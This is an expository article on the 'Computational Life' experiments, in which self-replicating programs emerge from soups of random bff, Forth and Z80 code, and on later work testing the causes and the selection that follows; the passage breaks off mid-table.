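# Self-replicating programs from random code: the "Computational Life" experiment

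## How the experiment works and how a program copies itself

The Computational Life experiment is a computer simulation in which programs that can copy themselves arise in a population of random programs. Eight researchers from Google and the University of Chicago, including Agüera y Arcas and Alakuijala, described it in *Computational Life* (June 2024). They started with a population of programs made of random bytes, let them run in pairs and overwrite one another, and did not reward copying. In many runs, a program appeared that wrote working copies of itself over other programs, and its copies soon filled the population.

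The explanation of how the first self-copying program arises has since changed. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two of the original authors, found that suitably tuned random mutation produces one at least as easily as encounters between programs do. The encounters are still needed for the copies to spread.

### Replication, selection and fitness functions

In this experiment, a self-replicator is a program that, when it runs, overwrites another program with a copy of itself that can make further copies. Spreading alone is not enough. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye, which spreads throughout water but which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

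Once there are replicators, natural selection can begin. It needs variation (the replicators differ), inheritance (copies resemble their originals) and unequal copying (some variants leave more copies than others). Variants that leave more copies then become more common without anyone having to judge them. In a population of fixed size, each new copy replaces something else, so the rest of the population shrinks.

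Unlike this experiment, most software that uses evolution to solve problems relies on a fitness function, which an engineer writes to score each candidate. The software keeps and duplicates the candidates that score best. The biologist Thomas Ray complained in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the candidates in such a simulator contain no mechanism for replication, and that the simulator copies them according to criteria its designer has built in.

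*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes one intermediate case. Programs that solve a given polynomial interact more often, but the system never copies them, and a good solver that cannot replicate is soon overwritten by copies of one that can. The 2024 experiment does not score programs, and its software never copies them.

### Earlier systems

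In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another as complex as itself. One part of the machine reads a tape of instructions and builds what they describe, and another part copies the tape for the offspring. Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter from a book by Agüera y Arcas, stresses that because the instructions are copied, a change to them passes to the next generation, so the design can evolve. But von Neumann designed his replicator by hand, and for a long time most researchers in the field did the same.

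Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, is the best-known example. It was a virtual computer with 32 instructions and a block of memory of about 60,000 bytes, which Ray called the soup. Ray put a hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions into the soup, and it could only copy itself. Its descendants diversified, and some became parasites that relied on other programs' code. Ray said explicitly that he was skipping the origin of life and starting from something closer to the Cambrian explosion. Avida, a similar later platform, also normally starts from hand-written replicators. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) instead reports a search of 3 billion random Avida sequences that found 170 replicators.

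Other researchers wanted the replicator to arise on its own. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces this line of work from Nils Barricelli's "numerical organisms" of the 1950s to the Google experiment. In Coreworld (1990), Steen Rasmussen and colleagues let machine instructions run and interfere with one another in a shared memory, but complex and stable programs did not evolve because almost any change to the code broke it. John Koza had more success with programs in the language Lisp, in work that Sipper's *Self-Replication* (1998) dates to 1994. According to Cotler and colleagues, Koza found self-replicating programs by random search and then evolved them further.

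The closest forerunner is Amoeba, a Tierra-like system that Andrew Pargellis introduced in 1996. He started it from random instructions, and replicators emerged. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a later version, whose instructions were chosen so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to replicate. Colonies still formed from programs that had only seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that execute the code. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes a phase of self-organisation before the first replicators, in which building blocks spread and then combined.

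Spontaneous replicators were known before 2024, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues presented the way theirs arose as new. They reported that replicators tend to arise in several simple languages with no fitness function, with or without background mutation. They attributed this mainly to programs running and rewriting themselves and one another, an explanation the 2026 work disputes.

### The bff language

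Most of the experiments use bff, a family of small languages adapted from Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993. Brainfuck has eight instructions and a single head that moves along a tape of memory. The program is stored separately from the tape, so it can't change its own code. Bff puts the program on the tape. The same 64 bytes are both code and memory, so a running program can alter its own instructions. Bff also replaces Brainfuck's input and output instructions with ones that copy a byte from one place on the tape to another, which requires a second head.

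The main dialect of the 2024 paper has ten instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | move head 0 one byte to the left |
| `>` | move head 0 one byte to the right |
| `{` | move head 1 one byte to the left |
| `}` | move head 1 one byte to the right |
| `-` | subtract 1 from the byte under head 0 |
| `+` | add 1 to the byte under head 0 |
| `.` | copy the byte under head 0 to the position of head 1 |
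| `,` | copy the byte under head 1 to the position of head 0 |
| `[` | if the byte under head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | if the byte under head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

A separate pointer tracks the next instruction. The two brackets make loops possible. Without a loop, a program would need a separate instruction for every step of copying a long string.

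A byte can take 256 values, and only ten of them are instructions, so a random tape of 64 bytes holds two or three instructions on average. The pointer passes over the other 246 values, which serve as data or filler. Zero is one of these, but the brackets test for it. In *Computational Life*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, two of the authors said they wanted the language to be as permissive as possible, because in a stricter one nearly every random program would stop with an error.

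Antikythera's chapter describes a dialect with seven instructions. Knierim and colleagues mostly use another, bff_selfmove, which has a single copy instruction and moves the reading head along automatically after each copy. They repeated their experiments in several dialects and got very similar results.

### One epoch of the soup

The soup starts as 2^17 (131,072) tapes, with every byte chosen independently at random. In each epoch, the simulation pairs the tapes at random and does the following with each pair:

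1. It joins the two tapes end to end, which gives one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It sets both heads and the instruction pointer to the first byte and runs the joined tape as a single program.
3. It stops after 2^13 steps (8,192), or earlier if the pointer runs off the end or meets a bracket that has no partner. Whatever the program has changed by then stays changed.
4. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

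Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this like a chemical reaction. If A and B are two tapes and AB is the two joined, then

A + B → split(exec(AB)) = A′ + B′

where exec stands for running the program. The order matters, because execution begins in A. If A contains an unmatched bracket near its start, the code in B never runs at all. For a self-replicator S that meets an arbitrary tape F (the letter suggests food), the reaction becomes S + F → S + S.

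The simulation never adds or removes tapes. Apart from pairing them, it intervenes only through background mutation, which by default replaces about 0.024% of the bytes with random ones in each epoch, or about 2,000 out of 8.4 million. The authors told The Cognitive Revolution that replicators also arise with mutation switched off.

In the early epochs, most runs change nothing that matters. A stray `+` raises a byte by one, or a stray `,` copies a byte a few places along. After a takeover, the soup is full of copying loops, and the number of instructions a typical interaction executes rises into the thousands.

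### A program that copies itself

The worked example in *Computational Life* uses a five-character loop, `[{.>]`. Suppose a tape begins with this loop, contains no zero bytes, and comes first in its pair. Both heads are on byte 0 of the joined tape. The opening bracket tests that byte and, because it is not zero, lets execution continue.

Next, `{` moves head 1 one place to the left, which wraps it round from byte 0 to byte 127, at the far end of the partner's half. The `.` copies the byte under head 0 to that position. Then `>` moves head 0 forward to byte 1, and `]` jumps back for another pass because that byte is not zero. The second pass copies byte 1 to position 126, the third copies byte 2 to position 125, and so on, so the copy is written in reverse order.

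After 64 passes, which take a few hundred of the 8,192 available steps, the program has copied the byte at each position i of the first tape to position 127 − i. This overwrites the partner tape with a reversed copy of the first.

For most programs, a reversed copy would be useless, because execution starts at the left, where the copy has the end of the original. The program in the example still works when reversed because it is a palindrome, so it reads the same in both directions. A toy version with 12-byte tapes is short enough to follow by hand. The letter a is filler, and the q's are the partner's old contents.

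| Passes completed | First tape | Second tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` | `qqqqqqqqqqqq` |
| 1 | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` | `qqqqqqqqqqq[` |
| 5 | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` | `qqqqqqq]>.{[` |
| 7 | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` | `qqqqqaa]>.{[` |
| 12 | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` | `[{.>]aa]>.{[` |

The loop keeps running after the copy is complete, with head 0 moving forward into the second tape and head 1 moving backward into the first. Because the two halves are now mirror images, head 1 replaces each byte with an identical one, so the extra passes leave both tapes unchanged.

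To copy itself this way, a program needs the copying code at both ends, facing opposite ways. The filler between can be anything, so the program need not be a perfect palindrome. If the filler isn't symmetrical, the child differs from the parent, but the grandchild matches the parent. Knierim and colleagues had to allow for such replicators, which produce an exact copy only after an even number of runs.

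Zero bytes cause a more serious problem. If head 0 reaches a zero, the closing bracket does not jump back and the loop ends early. Copying starts at the far end of the partner's tape, so the start of that tape still holds the old code, and the unfinished copy will not run properly. The program in the paper therefore has a second loop around the first. With spaces added, it begins `[ [{.>] - ]` and ends with the same characters reversed. When the inner loop halts at a zero, the `-` subtracts 1, turning the zero into 255, and the outer bracket sends execution back to resume copying. Parent and child both end up with 255 where the parent had 0, so neither is strictly identical to the original tape, though both still replicate. In the interview, the authors said that the nested version they had on screen was handcrafted, but that replicators with the same resistance sometimes evolve, usually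 late in a run.

Cotler and colleagues point out that in systems of this kind the interpreter supplies most of the copying machinery. It fetches and executes the instructions, and in bff it also moves the heads and copies single bytes. The program that multiplies is a description, and the equipment that reads it is already part of the simulated world, whereas von Neumann's replicator had to build its own. This limits what bff can reveal about the origin of copying machinery. It matters less for natural selection, which needs only heritable differences in how often things get copied, and bff programs can have those.

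### High-order entropy

Because the soup held more than 100,000 tapes, notable changes had to be detected automatically. "Computational Life" defines a measure for this called high-order entropy, which compares two ways of describing the same data.

The first is Shannon entropy at the level of bytes. If p(b) is the share of all bytes that have the value b, it equals −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b). It depends only on how common each value is and takes no account of order. Its maximum is 8 bits per byte, when all 256 values are equally frequent. The second is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the data, divided by the number of bytes. This takes advantage of every regularity there is. No algorithm can compute it in general, so the authors use the size of the soup after compression with Brotli, a standard compressor, as a stand-in. Then

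high-order entropy = byte-level entropy − compressed bits per byte.

"Computational Life" gives the example of a string made half of A's and half of B's. Its Shannon entropy is 1 bit per character whatever the order of the letters. If all the A's come first, the string compresses to almost nothing, so the difference between its entropy and its compressed size per character is close to 1. If the letters are shuffled at random, compression saves almost nothing and the difference is close to 0.

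The starting soup resembles the shuffled string. Its byte-level entropy is about 8 bits and a compressor cannot shrink it, so its score is about zero. A soup of identical copies of one tape whose 64 bytes all differ has a byte-level entropy of 6 bits, because each value makes up 1/64 of the total. The compressor stores the tape once with a note to repeat it, which takes almost no space per byte of soup, so the score is about 6. If the tape is a palindrome, each value appears at least twice and the score cannot exceed 5. After a takeover, real soups score below these figures because their tapes repeat some values and mutation keeps the copies from being identical. A soup of only zeros scores zero because it has no byte-level entropy. A measure of structure should give completely uniform and completely random soups the same low score.

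As a check, the researchers gave every byte in a run its own label, and whenever a program copied a byte, the label went with it. When a replicator takes over, the number of distinct labels collapses because most of the soup descends from a few original bytes. The collapse coincided with the jump in high-order entropy, which takes much less computation to measure.

Both measures, however, describe the soup as a whole. One replicator among 131,072 tapes barely changes the compressed size, and the score moves only when there are many copies, so a replicator that disappears after a few copies goes undetected. The authors said in 2024 that they expected other replicators had come and gone unseen in the run they were showing. It was hard to tell whether any one program was a replicator, since a program might copy only part of itself or put the copy in a shifted position, and much easier to tell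 whether the soup was full of replicators.

The 2024 measurements therefore show when replicators took over a run, but not when the first one appeared or whether a run without a takeover had produced any. Knierim and colleagues later built a detector for single programs. It runs a candidate against random tapes, runs the resulting copy against fresh random tapes, and after five such generations counts how many bytes remain unchanged in their original positions. This let them time the first replicator's appearance separately from its spread.

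## What produces the first self-replicator: tests of interaction against chance

The first replicator in a soup could be among the random tapes at the start, arise through background mutation, or arise when programs run and overwrite one another. In 2024, the researchers tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the conditions and counting how often replicators took over. A direct search for the first replicator in the 2026 experiments led to a different conclusion.

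### The 2024 controls

*Computational Life* ran each of the following set-ups 1,000 times and counted a run as a takeover when high-order entropy, its measure of structure, rose sharply.

| Set-up | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random soup, 0.024% background mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random soup, 0.024% background mutation | 128 | 0.3% (3 runs) |
| The same, with one hand-written replicator planted in the soup | 128 | 22% |
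| Random soup, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs tested whether the starting soup already contained a replicator. In 128 epochs, a replicator's copies had enough time to fill the soup, but it could also die out early, because in half of its interactions it is the second program of the pair and the first may destroy it. The planted replicator took over in only 22% of runs. If random replicators survive about as often, the three takeovers in the short runs imply that roughly 14 of the 1,000 soups contained a replicator at the start, far too few to explain takeovers in about 400 of the 1,000 long runs.

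The runs without mutation tested the second source. These runs also used a fixed sequence of pairings, so no new randomness entered after the start. To the researchers' surprise, takeovers were slightly more common than in the default set-up. A separate series varied only the mutation rate. Higher rates brought takeovers sooner, but takeovers were about as frequent with no mutation as at the default rate.

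"Computational Life" concludes that replicators arise "mostly due to self-modification and interaction among different programs". For one run, it traces labelled bytes back to the tape where the first replicator appeared, around epoch 2,355, and shows bytes moving from one tape to another as the replicator formed.

The controls are strong evidence that the first replicator isn't already in the starting soup, and they show that it can arise without background mutation. But they don't show what the interactions contribute. A stray `+` or copy instruction in a running random program changes a byte as blindly as a mutation does, so a soup with mutation switched off still has a steady supply of accidental changes. Interactions might assemble replicators out of useful parts, or they might simply produce so many variants that one happens to replicate, and counting takeovers can't distinguish between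 the two.

### Symbiogenesis as an explanation

Agüera y Arcas soon argued for the first possibility. He borrowed the biological term symbiogenesis, which means the origin of a new kind of organism through the merger of simpler ones. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which descends from a bacterium that another cell engulfed about two billion years ago. In Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), he called the joining of bits of code into a replicator "a symbiotic event" and considered the process a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. The abstract of a 2025 lecture, Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that digital life evolves through such mergers and not through random mutation and selection.

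His chapter for Antikythera describes the process in stages. At first, single instructions occasionally produce other instructions, for example when a copy instruction happens to copy one. Bytes that are not instructions can't produce anything, so the amount of code slowly rises. Some instructions then form autocatalytic sets, which are cycles whose members help produce one another. Short programs appear next, with loops that copy part of a tape, often to the wrong place. These fragments overwrite one another and combine until one combination copies a whole tape.

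The chapter illustrates this with the history of every byte in one run. A full-tape replicator appeared just before the run reached 6 million interactions. Its parts were modified copies of a shorter, imperfect replicator.

Agüera y Arcas considered the runs without mutation his best evidence. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, that a soup of 1,000 tapes starts with only 64,000 random bytes, in which one can barely find three working instructions in a row. His arithmetic is sound, since in a dialect with seven instructions among 256 byte values, a run of three should occur about once in 64,000 bytes.

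However, bff skips bytes that are not instructions, so the parts of a replicator don't have to be next to each other. Counting only consecutive instructions therefore underestimates the probability that a replicator forms by chance. The argument also covers only the starting soup. After millions of interactions, the programs have changed many bytes, and the number of changes alone could produce a replicator without any merger of working parts.

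### Detecting the first replicator directly

Knierim and colleagues tested this possibility with their detector for single programs after Vassilis Papadopoulos pointed out how quickly replicators arise by chance.

The detector runs a candidate, and then each copy in turn, against random noise. After five runs, the first half of the joined tape should hold the fourth-generation copy and the second half the fifth. The detector repeats this chain nine times with different noise and compares the results:

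- For the fourth generation, it counts the byte positions at which at least three of the nine copies match the original program. A program that reverses itself with each copy is back in its original order by then.
- For the fifth generation, it counts the positions at which at least three of the nine copies agree with one another.

The lower count is the program's score, from 0 to 64, and a program that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because some replicators work well but leave some unimportant bytes uncopied. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but any threshold above about 20 gave similar results. The test misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position. It also examines programs one at a time, so it would miss a group whose members can only reproduce together.

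Over 100 runs of the bff soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs. "Computational Life" compares this with drawing complete tapes at random, with no interactions between them.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
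|---|---|---|
| Bff soup | 5,000,000 | |
| Random tapes, all 256 byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 | about 6 times slower |
| Random tapes with the soup's own byte frequencies | 1,700,000 | about 3 times faster |
| Random tapes, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 | about 11 times faster |
| The same, with byte 64 favoured as if it were an instruction | 94,000 | about 53 times faster |

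Knierim and colleagues describe the last result as "roughly a factor of 25", but their figures give about 53 when both quantities are counted in programs. Dividing the soup's 2.5 million interactions by 94,000 programs gives a ratio close to 25.

Random search finds a replicator faster than the soup only when its bytes come from a suitable distribution, and it is slower when all values are equally likely. The soup's own frequencies describe the bytes that its programs write shortly before a takeover, so a search that uses them benefits from interactions that have already happened. In the last two cases, people chose the distribution. Making half the bytes instructions takes little insight, but favouring byte 64 takes some knowledge of how a replicator works. In this dialect, bytes on the tape set the starting positions of the heads. If the heads start 64 places apart, each is at the same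 point in its own half of the joined tape, and the program can make an exact copy without first aligning them.

Adami and LaBar (2015) showed earlier, in *From Entropy to Information*, how much the distribution matters. They generated a billion random strings of seven letters and looked for the word "origins". They never found it when all letters were equally likely, but found it twice when they drew the letters with the frequencies of ordinary English. A random search does better when the parts turn up in roughly the proportions the target requires.

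### Small changes instead of fresh tapes

Drawing a new tape replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction changes only a few. In bff_selfmove, the dialect Knierim and colleagues mainly used, an interaction changes about 1 byte in 100 at first and about 1 in 50 shortly before a takeover. For a closer comparison, they started with a random soup, gave every byte a fixed chance of mutating, independently of the other programs, then tested all the programs and repeated the process. The next table gives the number of programs tested per replicator found, in millions. The figure for the soup is 5 million.

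| New bytes drawn from | 1 byte in 200 changed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally | 950 | 440 | 200 |
| The soup's own frequencies | 35 | 19 | 10 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 7.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with byte 64 favoured | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

At the two rates observed in the soup, mutation takes 40 to 90 times as long as interaction to produce the first self-replicator when all byte values are equally likely, and two to four times as long when new bytes follow the soup's own frequencies. This suggests that interactions have some advantage over random changes of similar size and composition, although the match is approximate because both the rate and the frequencies shift during a run.

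The half-and-half mixture, by contrast, is faster than the soup at both of these rates but slower at 1 in 200. With byte 64 favoured, mutation is faster than the soup at all three rates.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that the soup is no better than a simple random process at finding replicators. That is correct if the random process can be tuned. This result undermines the idea that interaction is an unusually powerful way to search for programs, but interaction is still much better than untuned mutation that starts from uniform noise.

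### Blocking mergers

These comparisons show that independent mutation can find replicators, but the replicators in the soup might still depend on mergers. Knierim and colleagues tested this by preventing mergers beyond a certain complexity. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more consecutive bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so they form a family tree.

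The researchers limited either the depth of this tree or its width, meaning the number of distinct parents a string could have. If an interaction exceeded the limit, they cancelled it and returned both tapes to the soup unchanged. According to an earlier claim, such limits would stop replicators from emerging.

The detector showed that replicators still emerged, though somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as 2. The limits did prevent them from taking over.

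Under the strictest limit, programs could not copy bytes and could change them only with `+` and `-`. Even then, 40% of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs.

The 2024 controls still show that most takeovers do not start from a replicator in the original soup, and they are still good evidence that bff doesn't need background mutation. But the inference that interaction is the main cause of the first replicator relied on treating a takeover as a sign that a replicator had arisen. A takeover requires interaction however the first replicator arose, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

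The tests count more heavily against the symbiogenesis account, because replicators appear without a long series of mergers, and even without any copying. Symbiogenesis can describe how a particular replicator came together, but it isn't needed to explain why replicators arise in bff. Some of the process it describes does happen. Byte histories record mergers, and the soup becomes richer in useful code before a takeover. Random tapes with the soup's late byte frequencies are about 17 times as likely to be replicators as tapes of uniform noise, which helps to explain why the soup does better than uniform sampling.

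Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the 2026 paper. He and his colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different sources, but they no longer consider program interaction in bff an effective model of it.

### Why some languages never produced a replicator

"Computational Life" also tested languages outside the bff family, and the results varied widely. Forth is a family of languages whose programs keep their working values on a stack, where the last value added is the first removed. In the variant tested, one byte can replicate by itself. If it runs while the stack is empty, it copies itself to the first position of the partner's tape. About one random tape in 256 begins with this byte, so a soup of 131,072 tapes would contain about 500 such copiers at the start.

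Programs that copied whole tapes soon followed, and the researchers report that these built on the one-byte copier. Almost all of the 1,000 runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In Forth, a simple replicator seems to be a step towards a larger one. The merger-blocking experiments used bff, so they don't show whether Forth needs that step.

By contrast, random soups produced no replicators in SUBLEQ or its variant RSUBLEQ4, even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or negative. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write in it took 60 bytes. They then designed RSUBLEQ4, in which programs refer to memory locations by their distance from the current instruction, and got the length down to 25 bytes. When they planted a hand-written replicator in a soup, its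 copies often took over quickly, so both languages can support replication once it has begun.

Each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a program 256 times less likely to arise from uniform noise. The chance of getting 25 specified bytes right is 256^−25, or about 1 in 10^60. This overstates the difficulty of producing a self-replicator by chance, since other programs may replicate too and some bytes may be free to vary.

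Adami and LaBar measured how large this effect can be in Avida, the artificial-life platform with 26 instructions. If N_e of the N possible sequences of a given length can replicate, and the alphabet has D symbols, they define the information content of a replicator as

I = −log_D(N_e / N).

A replicator's information content is the number of symbols that would have to be exactly right to give the same odds of finding one by chance. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random sequences of 15 Avida instructions and found 58 replicators, which corresponds to an information content of about 5 instructions. The chance of drawing the exact sequence of Avida's hand-written replicator, which also has 15 instructions, is much lower, at about 6 × 10^−22. By the same formula, one replicator per 29 million random bff tapes corresponds to only about three exact bytes. There is no similar estimate for SUBLEQ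 because no replicators appeared in those experiments.

The length of the shortest known replicator is thus only a rough guide, and it does not account for which bytes are common in the soup. In the 2026 experiments, changing the byte frequencies alone altered the number of random tapes needed by a factor of about 300. Programs running in a bff soup change these frequencies. The SUBLEQ soups, however, remained almost completely random, with no visible change in the kinds of strings they contained, probably because subtracting one random byte from another generally gives another random byte.

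The environment can also matter. The researchers adapted the same Forth instruction set to a single long tape with no separate programs, and no replicators arose, although a hand-written one filled the whole tape when they planted it. With a different Forth instruction set, replicators capable of filling the tape usually emerged after about 180 billion executed instructions, which took around a minute.

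*Computational Life* suggests that length plays a critical role but is not the only factor. Agüera y Arcas told Carroll that when a language produces no replicators, the wait is probably just too long to observe. With background mutation this must be true in principle, since every possible tape will eventually appear. But if the odds for RSUBLEQ4 are anywhere near 1 in 10^60, no computer could run the soup for long enough.

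## What happens after self-replicators appear: spread, competition and selection

Once a self-replicator starts to spread, its copies compete with one another for tapes. Which ones last depends on how reliably they copy themselves and on how earlier replicators have changed the soup.

### An extinction and a second takeover

*Computational Life* uses labelled bytes to trace one run past the appearance of the first self-replicator. In a run without a takeover, the number of distinct labels slowly falls from 8.4 million to about 3 million, then levels off because mutation adds new labels as fast as accidental copying removes old ones. In the traced run, the first self-replicator appeared around epoch 2,355 and spread quickly. High-order entropy jumped, fell back, and rose again only when a different family of replicators took over.

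The byte zero caused the setback. According to the *Computational Life* interview, the early replicators wrote with head 0 and read with head 1. After each copied byte, head 0 moved to the next byte to be replaced, and the loop ended if that byte was zero. Copying began at the far end of the partner's tape, so a zero there stopped it almost at once. A short burst of copying left zeros at the ends of tapes throughout the soup, after which the replicators could overwrite almost nothing. They died out, and the soup looked much as it had before they appeared.

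The family that eventually took over used the heads the other way round. Its loop tested the byte it was reading, so zeros in the partner's tape no longer interrupted the copying. A zero in the replicator's own tape still could, but this is a much smaller handicap because a single tape without zeros can keep such a lineage going, whereas the early replicators needed the tapes around them to be free of zeros.

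"Computational Life" reports that this kind of extinction is not typical. Most of the runs show one sharp rise and no reversal, and the traced run happened to be the one the standard settings produced. But a lone replicator often dies before it spreads at all, as the low success rate of planted replicators showed.

Even after a takeover, the tapes are not all identical. Mutation changes bytes that play no part in copying, and variants that copy equally well persist side by side. "Computational Life" predicts that a much more efficient variant would displace the others.

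### Takeover speed in a mixed soup and on a grid

In the standard soup, any program can meet any other. While replicators are rare, nearly every partner is something they can overwrite, so their number grows by a roughly constant factor g per epoch. Starting from one, they fill half of a soup of n programs after about

t = log(n/2) / log g

epochs. If a replicator copied itself whenever it came first in a pair and always survived when it came second, g would be 1.5, and half of the 131,072 tapes would hold copies after about 27 epochs. Real replicators do not always survive, so they spread more slowly.

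*Computational Life* also describes a soup of 32,400 bff programs on a grid of 240 by 135 cells, where programs can interact only if they are at most two cells apart in each direction. Replicators in the middle of an occupied area can overwrite only other replicators, so they spread into new cells only from the edge. The edge advances by at most two cells per epoch, so the time to cross the grid is proportional to its side length, which is √n for a square grid of n programs. Quadrupling the number of programs therefore doubles the crossing time, whereas in the idealised mixed soup it would add only three or four epochs to the time replicators take to spread.

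A grid also delays competition between distant lineages, which can change independently until they meet. In a mixed soup, the descendants of a better copier soon meet every other lineage. In a grid run with Forth programs, one replicator quickly filled the space, and its descendants later diverged. After 20,000 steps, several slightly different replicators were still competing.

### Successive replicators on emulated processors

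The 2024 experiment also ran programs on an emulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The researchers filled a grid with random 16-byte programs, repeatedly joined two neighbours in random order, and ran each pair for 256 instructions. Programs mutated at random throughout.

The Z80 keeps its stack in the same memory as the programs, and each PUSH instruction adds two bytes to the stack. At the start of each run, the stack pointer was set to the end of the joined tape, so the first program could write into the second by pushing values. Replicators that worked this way spread across the grid, and several variants coexisted. In most runs, they eventually gave way to replicators that used LDIR or LDDR, instructions that copy a whole block of memory, although the experiment did not reward the change.

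Selection did not always lead to better copying machinery. On an emulated Intel 8080 processor with one long tape, the replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated, and the researchers never saw a replicator that used a loop replace them. In a Forth soup, also on one long tape, many replicators had a long stretch of useless code before a short copying section. The researchers think the likely reason is that execution could begin anywhere, and starting in the middle of the copying code usually caused an error. The useless code made such starts less likely, but it also reduced the number of copies a replicator could make.

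"Computational Life" (2024) calls its evidence for growing complexity anecdotal. The paper shows that one type of replicator can replace another, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or determine why.

### Rewarding programs that solve problems

Francesco Cicala and colleagues measured such a change in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026). They started with 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs and divided them among 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Every niche had its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n.

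In each epoch, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The simulation then tested the programs it had picked as possible first partners on three inputs between 0 and 15, with answers taken modulo 256. A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of interacting, and success raised that chance to as much as 1, minus a penalty for the number of instructions used. The partner was a neighbour in 95% of pairings and could come from any niche in the rest.

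The 2024 soup had no such reward, and its programs interacted regardless of what they computed. In both experiments, programs had to copy themselves.

The early replicators again used the stack. Cicala and colleagues call them Load–Push replicators because they repeat a pair of instructions that loads two bytes and pushes them into the partner. They have no loop, so they need the entire 32-byte tape. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell. LDIR replicators later took over. Their copying code can be as short as four bytes, which leaves most of the tape free for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew.

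The researchers compared 100 runs with tasks to 100 without. LDIR replicators displaced Load–Push replicators in both sets, but considerably faster with tasks. More frequent interaction cannot explain the difference, because every selected pair interacted in the runs without tasks.

LDIR replicators would have had an advantage even without the reward, because they withstand mutation better. A random change has only a one-in-eight chance of hitting an LDIR replicator's four-byte copying section, whereas every byte of a Load–Push replicator is copying code. When the researchers mutated sample programs once, four times or eight times, the LDIR programs were the most likely to keep making exact copies.

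Disabling LDIR and two related instructions increased the effect of the tasks. The remaining related instruction, LDD, copies one byte at a time, so a compact replicator needed its own loop. The researchers tested one that used 11 bytes. With tasks, LDD replicators consistently took over, though much more slowly than LDIR replicators. Without tasks, they still had not fully taken over after 10 million epochs. Rewarding arithmetic therefore helped a more elaborate method of copying spread, even though the tasks never rewarded copying itself.

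#### The effect of a running cost

A successful program's chance of interacting was 1 − Ck/512, where k is the average number of instructions it executed during the test and C sets the penalty for longer execution. Cicala and colleagues varied C from 0 to 0.7 in 800 runs. Programs executed fewer instructions when C was higher, mainly because they acquired a HALT instruction that stopped them once they had computed the answer. C did not affect how often solutions emerged.

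A minority of programs halted during the test but not during interactions. The processor's register D, a small storage location, held the input during the test and zero during an interaction, so a program could halt if D was not zero and copy itself if D was zero. Some programs used a similar check to skip the copying code during the test, which let them run 32 to 46 fewer instructions. The penalty for running instructions during the test therefore changed when programs copied themselves, even though it did not apply to copying during an interaction.

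#### Isolated populations and harder polynomials

When niches exchanged no material, programs solved only linear polynomials. With some exchange, they also solved harder ones. They did poorly on these when half of all partners came from the whole population, and much better when 5% did.

Population size does not explain why isolated niches failed. In another experiment, the researchers ran each task separately and gave the same polynomial to all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many programs as one niche normally held. Across these runs, the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Rewarding nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

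The researchers think solutions to easy problems became starting points for harder ones. To test this, they gave the whole population a sequence of tasks. A sequence based on the ancestry of earlier solvers, beginning with 2n and n² + n, worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one that began with n, n² and n³. This supports the idea, but the ancestry records show only which solved niche last contributed material to a lineage. The code that solved the task may have come from elsewhere.

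For problem-solving alone, evolved replication was a handicap. The researchers compared 2,000 ordinary runs with 2,000 in which the simulation did the copying.

| Polynomials | Runs that solved a task, evolved copying | Runs that solved a task, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | large majority | large majority |
| 10 quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

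Built-in copying made no errors and left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. Evolved copying led to solutions by more varied routes, but the variety did not produce more solutions.

### Stealing from a shared energy supply

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made execution depend on a limited supply of energy. Their soup held 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Each program received 24 units of energy per epoch, could store up to 255, and used one unit for each instruction it executed. Both programs in a pair ran at the same time on the joined tape, and a program's chance of executing the next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy.

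An added instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner but delivered only 80% of it to the program that executed it. The rest was lost. For a program that spends 11 units on copying itself, the researchers' payoff formula gives the following changes in energy when a theft takes 16 units:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
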